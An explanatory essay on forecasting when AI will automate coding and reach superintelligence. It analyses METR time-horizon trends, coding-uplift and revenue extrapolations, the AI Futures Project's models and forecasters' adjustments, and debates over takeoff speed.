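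Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks directly from the AIs' successes and failures. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was about an hour, so the best models moved through most of this range between those releases. Some of the growth in horizons during those years therefore exaggerates the underlying progress. Yet horizons kept growing just as fast after the best models had passed this range.

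In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another reader pointed out that the superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* scenario showed 4 hours by the end of 2025, and called the result strong evidence against the curve. The curve did prove too high for 2025, since even Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour.

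The modelers answered in *tdko's Shortform* with redrawn curves. They had fixed a bug in how the model handled AI speeding up research, and they showed only the superexponential runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. The corrected curves matched the past much better but predicted GPT-5's result slightly worse. The modelers also said they were working on a much improved model.

The AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025. By the project's own comparison, the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from the forecasters expecting AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The new model still allowed for superexponential growth. In August 2026 the forecasters acknowledged that people strongly disagree about how much of this growth to expect, and that this can lead to vastly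 different predictions.

A forecaster can also leave out superexponential growth. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) did this, and also assumed that AI would never fully automate the research. It described both assumptions as deliberately conservative. Its 2032 date is for a different milestone from the AC, so the gap between that date and the project's dates doesn't measure the effect of superexponential growth alone. Anyone using these models should publish dates both with and without superexponential growth.

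### Which horizon is enough?

Nobody knows what horizon an AC needs. Kokotajlo divided the requirement by three after seeing one model, which suggests that the earlier figure was a loose guess. If a forecaster thinks the required horizon might be anywhere from one work-month (167 hours) to ten work-years (20,000 hours), the two ends are 6.9 doublings apart. At 3.6 months per doubling, the forecast date then has a range of 25 months, which is longer than the horizon would take to grow from 27 hours to one work-year.

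One reason for the uncertainty is that companies divide up their work. METR counts only tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems are not a thousand-hour task. If a company can split a year-long software project into week-long pieces, AIs with a horizon of a few weeks might be enough to replace its engineers. But someone also has to divide the project sensibly and notice when the plan is failing, and that job may last as long as the project. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an AC. They have since preferred to estimate the date from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work, because they are less uncertain about how much uplift an AC requires.

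The project's November revision relied even less on horizons. It came out ten days before METR's new figures and responded mainly to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Test tasks and real work

The AC is defined by what happens inside a company, where much of the work is less tidy than METR's tasks. These tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, and METR acknowledges that they are much cleaner than most paid work. In METR's studies, AIs did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

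Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in METR's November report that called for more judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results weaken the case for using the 27-hour horizon to forecast automated research, which depends on choosing worthwhile questions. They matter less for forecasts of the AC, which only has to replace software engineers.

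The gap between tests and real work could make the date later. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, the gap delays the milestone by about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations had predicted. If so, horizons on real work take longer than 3.6 months to double, and the delay would be greater.

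The size of Naam's gap is open to doubt. Naam compared the companies' figures with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than with METR's measurements of the same models. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which hasn't published similar data and may be ahead. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the AIs look worse. Even so, a forecaster who wants a date for the AC should give considerable weight to evidence from real work inside AI companies. A few more months of such data would show whether Naam is right about the growth rate.

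### The cost of measuring longer tasks

Timing people on longer tasks quickly becomes expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and used estimates for the rest.

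Timing people on the same number of tasks, each a work-year long, would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred work-years, and cost over $60 million at the same hourly rate. The results would take at least a year to arrive, and at the November pace horizons would have grown tenfold by then. For the foreseeable future, anyone who sets the requirement at a work-year will be extrapolating far beyond the longest tasks that people have been timed on.

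Estimating how long a task takes people is easier than timing them, but less accurate. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are also likely to be ones METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction for this lowered those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

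When evaluators run out of tasks hard enough to measure a model, they have to rely more on the trend they hoped to test. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on its knowledge of earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Forecasters shouldn't treat that judgment as a new measurement of the doubling time, because METR relied partly on the old trend to make it.

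## Revising the date from coding speed-up, revenue and a written scenario

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model used time horizons alone to date the Automated Coder (AC). That month the project added two other measures, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue. It also checked how closely events were following *AI 2027*, the scenario its members had published 16 months earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead each combined the results in their own way and arrived at median AC dates between November 2027 and January 2030.

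### Extrapolating the gain from AI

Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, rather than the uplift itself. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help. Suppose that uplift rises from 1.1 to 1.2, then to 1.4 and 1.8. The gain doubles at every step, while the uplift grows by 9%, then 17%, then 29%. Someone who saw only the first step and projected 9% growth would badly underestimate the later values.

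A simple model of automation also predicts steady growth in the gain. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest, the uplift is 1/(1 − *f*), and therefore

uplift − 1 = *f* / (1 − *f*)

The gain is the ratio of automated work to remaining work. The simpler timelines model that METR published in February 2026 assumes that *f*, the automated share of the work, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effective compute grows. Every tenfold increase in effective compute then multiplies the gain by the same factor, so the gain grows exponentially if effective compute does.

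The date then follows from three numbers:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time and 20x at AC, with the gain (uplift minus 1) doubling every 5 months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it takes 15 months, and the date is November 2027.

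The project's full model implies an uplift of 32x at AC. The forecasters expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because a company could let AIs do some coding less efficiently than people would. Using 32x would delay the date by only three and a half months. At Kokotajlo's doubling time, a requirement anywhere from 10x to 50x would spread the date over 12 months, compared with 25 months for the plausible range of required time horizons.

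A reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without human coders. The formula for *f* implies that people still do 5% of the work at a 20x speed-up, and if nothing ships without that 5%, the company still needs its engineers. One of the forecasters replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding and will eventually do all of it, so the speed-up is a fair proxy for how close AI is to that point.

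The full model builds in that assumption. Its automation curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI fully automates coding at some finite level of capability. METR, whose simpler model rules out full automation, called the 105% somewhat arbitrary. A forecaster who thinks some coding work will remain unautomated for years should put the AC later than the date the uplift formula gives.

### Evidence for the present uplift

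Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgment based on evidence that ranges from 1.04x to 4x. This table shows what other values would do to the date, counting from mid-August 2026 and keeping the other two inputs:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed to reach 20x | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The two lowest figures come from an experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025. METR paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. Ten of them had taken part in an earlier METR study, and they took 18% less time when they could use AI. The 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

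METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the experiment missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

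*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated how much this selection could matter. Assumptions chosen to favor AI raised the overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%, still far below 2x. But the experiment measured open-source work with the tools of late 2025, and Kokotajlo needed a figure for AI companies in August 2026. If the gain doubles every five months, a 1.2x speed-up at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 1.6x by then.

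The 4x figure comes from a staff survey that Anthropic described in April 2026 in its system card, or technical report, for Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff compared their productivity with the model to their productivity without any AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. According to METR (2026), the survey was a Slack poll of 130 people.

People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, the median reported gain in speed was 3x, but the median gains in the value of their work were only 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't need. METR also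 looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's 4x figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt defined uplift more strictly, as how much faster all employees would have to work, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, to make up for losing AI. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that uplift was 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering. If the gain over 1x doubles every five months, 1.75x in April becomes about 2.3x in August, which is close to Kokotajlo's 2x. If Greenblatt came to believe the 4x figure, their median for the AC would move from four years away to 1.3 years. Measuring uplift properly could therefore settle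 much of the disagreement about dates.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer uplift from the output of Anthropic's staff. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. A standard economic model then gives an uplift in their total output of 8 to the power of 0.5, or 2.8x. This estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work than the model assumes.

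Code quality matters more. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, Kwa's range falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the range falls further, to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x.

Those figures cover everything a researcher does. In Kwa's simplest model, the uplift on coding alone is the full 8x, and the formula would then put the AC in March 2027. That is almost certainly too early, because much of the extra code may be worth little. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents increased the amount of code but not the amount of finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

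### How quickly the gain is doubling

The doubling time rests mainly on two surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported a coding speed-up of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain above 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend in capability, so Lifland and colleagues corrected the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower.

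The project argued that exaggeration distorts the estimated size of the gain more than its doubling time. If employees always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles at the right rate. But the 1.25x from one survey was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x from the other was a geometric mean from a different sample. Some of the apparent growth could easily come from the change of sample and average.

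METR's survey used the same wording for three dates. The median respondent put the value of their work at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The gain above 1x therefore rose from 0.3 to 1 in a year, which means it doubled every 6.9 months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, that doubling time moves the AC to January 2029. The respondents' forecast for 2027 implies a much longer doubling time of about 20 months. However, they gave the 2025 figure from memory, and few of them worked at the companies where an AC would first appear.

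The inputs to METR's simpler model imply that the gain for AI research as a whole doubles every 5 to 14 months. With a doubling time of 14 months, the AC would arrive in mid-2031. Changing the doubling time from 3.5 months to 14 therefore moves the date further than changing the present uplift from 4x to 1.04x. A repeated survey of the same people at an AI company would be more useful to a forecaster than another one-off estimate of the present uplift.

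New evidence arrived in the autumn. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Greenblatt's rough formula relates such a figure to uplift:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × (uplift in all research labor)^0.55 + ⅓

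The ⅓ is the share of progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The exponent is below 1 because research also needs computing power for experiments. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, the uplift must be about 3.7x. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these give uplifts from 11x down to 2.8x. All of these uplifts are well above the 2x that Kokotajlo used in August, so it's not surprising that the forecasters shortened their timelines.

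How a coding speed-up converts into faster overall progress is disputed. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff reported, or about 40x. Greenblatt thought about 5x would be enough. METR was also unsure of its estimate and would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

### Revenue

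Revenue is much easier to observe than uplift. The forecasters guess how much annualized revenue the leading AI developer will have when it reaches the AC, and then estimate when its revenue will reach that level. They tie revenue to capability instead of to the calendar, so the revenue forecast changes if data centers grow more slowly or AI speeds up research.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model on the same scale, so no model has to take every test. Only differences between scores are meaningful. In August the project put the frontier at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year.

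Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points. At the current pace, that means tenfold growth a year, which Anthropic has achieved for several years. The forecasters expected a slowdown, so they used five- to sevenfold growth. If the AC requires ten times today's revenue, the wait is 12 months at tenfold growth and 15 months at sixfold. If it requires a hundred times, the waits are 24 and 31 months. Nobody has a good way to choose between those thresholds, so this method leaves the date uncertain by at least a year.

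Revenue can also grow for reasons that have little to do with capability. A company can move chips from research to serving customers, or change its profit margins. Readers of the August update pointed out that much of the revenue in 2026 came from trial projects at large firms and from computing deals that suppliers financed. Competition could instead hold revenue down by forcing prices lower while the models improve.

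In October 2026, as AI Forecast Ledger noted, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. METR made its estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic the same month. Anyone who tracked only OpenAI's revenue might have moved their date for the AC later when better evidence supported moving it earlier.

The ECI also has errors at the frontier. Anthropic calculated a version of the index for its own models and found that capability had grown between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on which earlier model divided the two periods. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, much as METR had too few long tasks.

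### Stretching the calendar of a written scenario

Forecasters can also work from a detailed scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027, with many dated predictions. A forecaster can later measure how fast AI is progressing compared with the scenario, and stretch or shrink the rest of its timeline to match.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, rated the pace of each quantity relative to the predictions, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at 65%. In August, with more data and some changes in method, the project put it at 70% to 90%.

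In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication in April 2025. Dividing 21 by the pace gives the stretched time:

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Months after April 2025 | Date of automated coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest average across categories | 36 | April 2028 |
| 65% | February, headline figure | 32 | December 2027 |
| 75% | February, mean of single predictions | 28 | August 2027 |
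| 84% | February, median of single predictions | 25 | May 2027 |
| 90% | August, top of the range | 23 | March 2027 |

The four February figures use the same predictions and outcomes, but their dates span 11 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average across categories, which stops a category with many predictions from dominating the result. However, a category with one poor measure then counts as much as one with several good ones. Kokotajlo used 75% in August.

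The choice of measures matters just as much. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the original timelines model, but only 66% of the pace of the faulty curve the project first published.

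Uplift was behind schedule in February because the forecasters had decided that uplift in early 2025 was lower than they thought when they wrote the scenario. A wrong starting point can delay every later date even when progress isn't slow, so expressing the delay as a pace is misleading. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

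Some of the improvement between February and August may also come from changes in grading. The project dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result had been disappointing. It kept a survey measure of public attention to AI, which was its biggest miss but has little to do with when AI can replace programmers. Grading only the measures connected with coding and AI research would be better for dating the AC.

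Simple stretching assumes that the pace stays the same. When Lifland and Kokotajlo used their model to allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the February date for automated coding moved from late 2027 to mid-2028. The scenario's boldest claims also concern 2027, so its accuracy about revenue and benchmarks up to 2026 is only weak evidence that coding automation will follow on schedule.

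### Mixing the methods

Each forecaster gives weights to the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods. The model combines the methods in a mixture, so the probability at every date is the weighted average of the three methods' probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives uplift a weight of 50% and the others 25% each. If the chance of an AC by the end of 2028 is 65% from uplift, 60% from time horizons and 40% from revenue, the combined chance is 57.5%.

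All three forecasters favored uplift. Kokotajlo gave it about half the weight, according to figures that a reader quoted from the project's website. In the same figures, the full model's median for the uplift method is October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple formula's. In the full model, doublings take less time as the AC approaches, and AI speeds up the research that improves it.

A mixture preserves disagreement between methods. If one method gives a 90% chance by 2030 and another gives 10%, equal weights produce 50%, and the combined curve stays wide. This makes sense for someone who thinks one of the methods is roughly right but can't tell which.

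### Adjusting for what the model leaves out

The forecasters then adjusted the mixture to get their all-things-considered forecasts. Kokotajlo changed it least. He moved the AC date one month earlier because the stretched scenario suggested mid-2027, and he made the curve slightly narrower because the methods gave similar results.

Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an AC from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. If no AC has arrived by January 2030, the model's figures imply about a two-in-three chance of one in the next five years, while Halstead's imply a one-in-two chance.

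Halstead's reasons for expecting a later date included unknown problems and a possible bottleneck in AI's judgment and alignment. If engineers can't trust what an AI tells them, making it more technically skilled may not speed them up much. Halstead also saw reasons to expect an earlier date, since the model's inputs dated from December 2025 and Halstead had since come to expect more spending on computing power.

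Lifland moved the date later, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model. Lifland also suspected that a shortage of good training data might slow progress more than the model assumed. The project's previous model had given a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the AC, while Lifland's own median was 2030. In August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate, which supported choosing a later date than the new model's. Lifland made a smaller adjustment this time because the new model had been tested more.

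That precedent was weaker than it looked, because Lifland checked an old forecast against a newer one, not against an actual arrival. By November, Lifland thought even a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Unknown errors can make a model's date too early or too late, so allowing for them should usually widen the curve in both directions. When the median is only a year or two away, though, most of the extra width has to fall on later dates.

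### Whether agreement is confirmation

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave almost the same date. How much confidence this agreement adds depends on how independent the methods' errors are. If each method's date has a standard error of two years and the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a standard error of about 1.2 years. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.8, the average's standard error is still about 1.9 years, and the agreement adds very little confidence.

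All three methods use the same model of how computing power, research staff and AI assistance drive progress, and differ mainly in how they set the capability an AC needs. If computing power grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early. The stretched scenario also overlaps with them, because its grading includes time horizons, revenue and uplift.

The same forecasters also chose the uncertain inputs, after publishing their own AC dates. They acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the inputs for uplift. The required horizon and revenue can be chosen so freely that forecasters could make the methods agree without noticing.

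Kokotajlo's slight increase in confidence was about as much as this agreement could support. A better test would be to ask people who hadn't seen the dates to choose the required uplift, horizon and revenue.

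## Getting from automated coding to superintelligence

An Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's programmers, may still be a long way from superintelligence (ASI). To turn Lifland and colleagues' August 2026 dates for the AC into dates for ASI, a forecaster must add an estimate of takeoff, the time between the two. Forecasters who agree about the AC can disagree about takeoff. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update expected the AC sooner than Lifland did but top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) later.

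Some models stop before takeoff begins. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers the automation of AI research but not what happens once a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists. METR expects that AI progress could be faster than its model predicts if superhuman research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

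The simplest way to turn a forecast for automated coding into one for a later milestone is to add a fixed delay. In April 2025 Lifland gave a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder and added a year to get 2031 for TED-AI. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model instead simulates the coding stage and takeoff together.

### How the model speeds up research

The model measures capability by effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. Better algorithms raise software efficiency, and researchers find them by running experiments.

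Experiments need both coding labor and computing power, and each has diminishing returns in the model. A hundred times as much coding labor counts as only ten times as much, because people or AIs working in parallel can't divide the work perfectly. Ten times as much computing power counts as about 4.5 times as much. Neither can fully replace the other in the model, so even unlimited coding labor would speed up research by only a finite factor. The project is very unsure of that factor, with a 90% interval from 2x to about 200x.

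If the factor is 20x, near the middle of that interval on a logarithmic scale, the model's formula gives these results:

| Change | Experiments run this many times as fast |
|---|---|
| 100 times the coding labor | 2.1 |
| 10,000 times the coding labor | 3.9 |
| Unlimited coding labor | 20 |
| 10 times the computing power for experiments | 2.5 |

An AC therefore speeds up research a good deal less than its coding output might suggest. Further acceleration comes from research taste, which multiplies the value of every experiment:

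research effort = research taste × speed of experiments

The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, had a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. AIs replace the researchers they outperform, starting with the worst, so a company's average taste rises slowly at first. It rises faster once everyone relies on the AIs' judgment.

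At 9 standard deviations above the median, far beyond any human researcher, the same rule would give a taste of about 45. Nobody knows whether experiments can be chosen that much better. The project's survey evidence for the rule comes from 12 people and covers only the human range. The model does include a limit on taste, so taste rises more slowly at very high levels.

Working against all this, ideas get harder to find as software improves:

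growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^*β*

If *β* is 1 and research effort stays constant, each doubling of software efficiency halves its growth rate. But better software also raises effective compute, which improves the AI's taste and so increases research effort. *m* is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If *m* is greater than *β*, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Progress then keeps accelerating until it approaches physical limits, even if the company gets no more chips.

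Small differences between *m* and *β* have large effects. Suppose software efficiency has to rise about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, and the first doubling takes 3 months. If *m* equals *β*, every doubling takes equally long and the total is 30 months. The total is 17 months if *m* exceeds *β* by 0.2, and 61 months if *m* is 0.2 below *β*.

With Lifland's original inputs, taste alone could sustain acceleration in 38% of runs. Many of the other runs also reached superintelligence quickly, because progress that starts fast enough can get there soon even while gradually slowing. The median run took five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence.

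That duration depends heavily on how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. It also depends on how far the other milestones are beyond a SAR. The model measures the distance from SAR to TED-AI in steps, each equal to the gap between a median human and a top one. The number of steps is another uncertain input.

### Why the medians don't add up

For each run, the model draws its inputs at random and records when the AC, SAR, TED-AI and ASI arrive. Putting the ASI dates from all the runs in order gives an arrival curve for ASI. Forecasters who skip this step and add the median takeoff to the median AC date can get a quite different answer, as three invented runs show:

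| Run | Years until AC | Years from AC to ASI | Years until ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The median wait for an AC is 2 years and the median takeoff is 3 years. These add up to 5 years, but the median wait for ASI is 7 years.

Pairing the same waits for AC with the same takeoffs in different ways gives median total times from 4 to 8 years. The median wait and the median takeoff add up to the median total if the earliest AC date has the shortest takeoff and the latest has the longest. If every takeoff is equally likely to follow every AC date, the median total is 6 years.

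A later AC can mean a slower or a faster takeoff, depending on what delays it. Slow growth in computing power would delay the AC and lengthen takeoff. But if automating coding turns out to need a more capable AI than people expect, the AC will arrive later and start closer to superintelligence.

In August, Halstead preserved these links when combining a personal AC forecast with the model's takeoffs. Each run kept its own takeoff, apart from two adjustments to its length, but Halstead weighted the runs so that their AC dates matched the personal forecast. In the example, a forecaster who considers a late AC more likely might give run C a weight of 60% and the others 20% each, which would make the median wait for ASI 8 years.

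Adjusting milestones separately can put them in the wrong order. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update noticed that Kokotajlo's median was December 2028 for a SAR and November 2028 for TED-AI, although TED-AI comes after SAR in the model. Kokotajlo had used his judgment to speed up the model's takeoff, and he probably didn't apply the same adjustment to the SAR date.

### The changes of August 2026

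In earlier versions of the model, better algorithms improved the AI without any delay for training. In reality, a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from many of these algorithms. The August version simulates that training run.

Suppose researchers need 4 months for one improvement, then 2 months, 1 month and half a month for the next three, or 7.5 months in all. If each improvement also needs a month of training before work on the next can begin, the total becomes 11.5 months. The extra month lengthens the 4-month step by a quarter but triples the half-month step. The AI Futures Project found that its change made takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs, and a very fast takeoff less likely.

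Halstead suspected that the model was still missing other steps that have to happen one after another, and allowed for them by giving each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum between the AC and TED-AI. A two-month takeoff would therefore have a 25% chance of becoming a six-month takeoff, while a year-long takeoff would be unaffected.

Halstead also shortened some of the longest takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and producing chips. In each run, Halstead capped the takeoff at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, choosing among the four options at random with equal probability. This halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years and divides the probability of one longer than ten years by four. Halstead thought that including the automation of hardware research would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely". The caps may be too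 weak to reflect that view, since they would only reduce a 40% chance of such a takeoff to 20%.

Lifland adjusted the forecast toward a faster takeoff for similar reasons, and to account for the automation of chip production and the wider economy. These adjustments were judgments about what the model omits, and there is no data yet on how quickly AI can build a chip factory.

New evidence about research taste also pointed to a faster takeoff. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and Halstead chose 2.69. Kokotajlo was already using 3, so AI gains standard deviations of taste about 30% faster in his version than in Lifland's.

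Lifland also raised the estimate of a top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median. When extended to 9 standard deviations, this small change raises taste from about 45 to 56 times the median, before applying the model's limit. The P-Zero tasks provide little evidence about that range, or about research questions whose answers are hard to check.

### Whether software alone is enough

The hardest question about takeoff is whether AI researchers can reach superintelligence mainly by improving software, or will have to wait for more chips and for data from the outside world. The scenario *AI 2027* took the faster view, that improving software would mainly be enough. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described a scenario in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, and the rapid construction of robots and factories begins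 only in the following year.

The best argument for this view is that better software gets more out of the chips a company already has. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases its estimate on three quantities:

- how much progress speeds up when AI first automates AI research
- the returns to further software research, *r*, which must be greater than 1 for progress to keep accelerating
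- how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits

The value of *r* falls if good ideas quickly become scarce or if extra researchers duplicate one another's work. A large initial speed-up can still produce much progress when *r* is a little below 1. The same is true in the AI Futures Project's model when *m* is a little below *β*. Whatever *r* is at first, returns fall and progress slows as software approaches its limits.

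The main objection to this argument is that computing power is limited. Some ideas work only at large scale, and even a researcher with excellent taste has to test them. If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold while the supply of chips grows at its usual pace, most of the researchers will be waiting for experiments to finish. The model accounts for this in the speed of experiments, but better taste can also make up for scarce chips in the model. Anyone who doubts that taste can replace experiments to that extent should expect a longer takeoff.

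METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reported a pilot study of experts and superforecasters. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up significantly, and that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to accelerate rapidly.

METR also asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median probability was 20.5%, and the superforecasters' was 18%. Those probabilities now look low, given METR's autumn 2026 estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had already doubled.

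The autumn evidence is less decisive about computing power. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) considers growth in computing power for experiments a likely driver of the acceleration. If that is right, some of the recent gain came from extra chips, and AI researchers can't produce more chips just by thinking harder. A forecaster who credits the whole gain to AI would then predict a takeoff that is too fast.

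Tadepalli's stronger objection to using this evidence for superintelligence is that METR studied the automation of AI research, while many people who forecast later dates expect the delay to come afterward, between a SAR and TED-AI. A SAR could be excellent at machine learning and still lack the data it needs to match the best surgeon or diplomat. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise argues that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence.

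Mowshowitz expects the remaining step to be quick, because a company can use a SAR to build better AIs. A SAR might well find ways to learn from less data, which would weaken Tadepalli's objection. But nobody has observed a SAR trying to do this, and the AI Futures Project largely assumes the answer in its model by placing TED-AI a certain number of steps beyond SAR on the same scale of progress.

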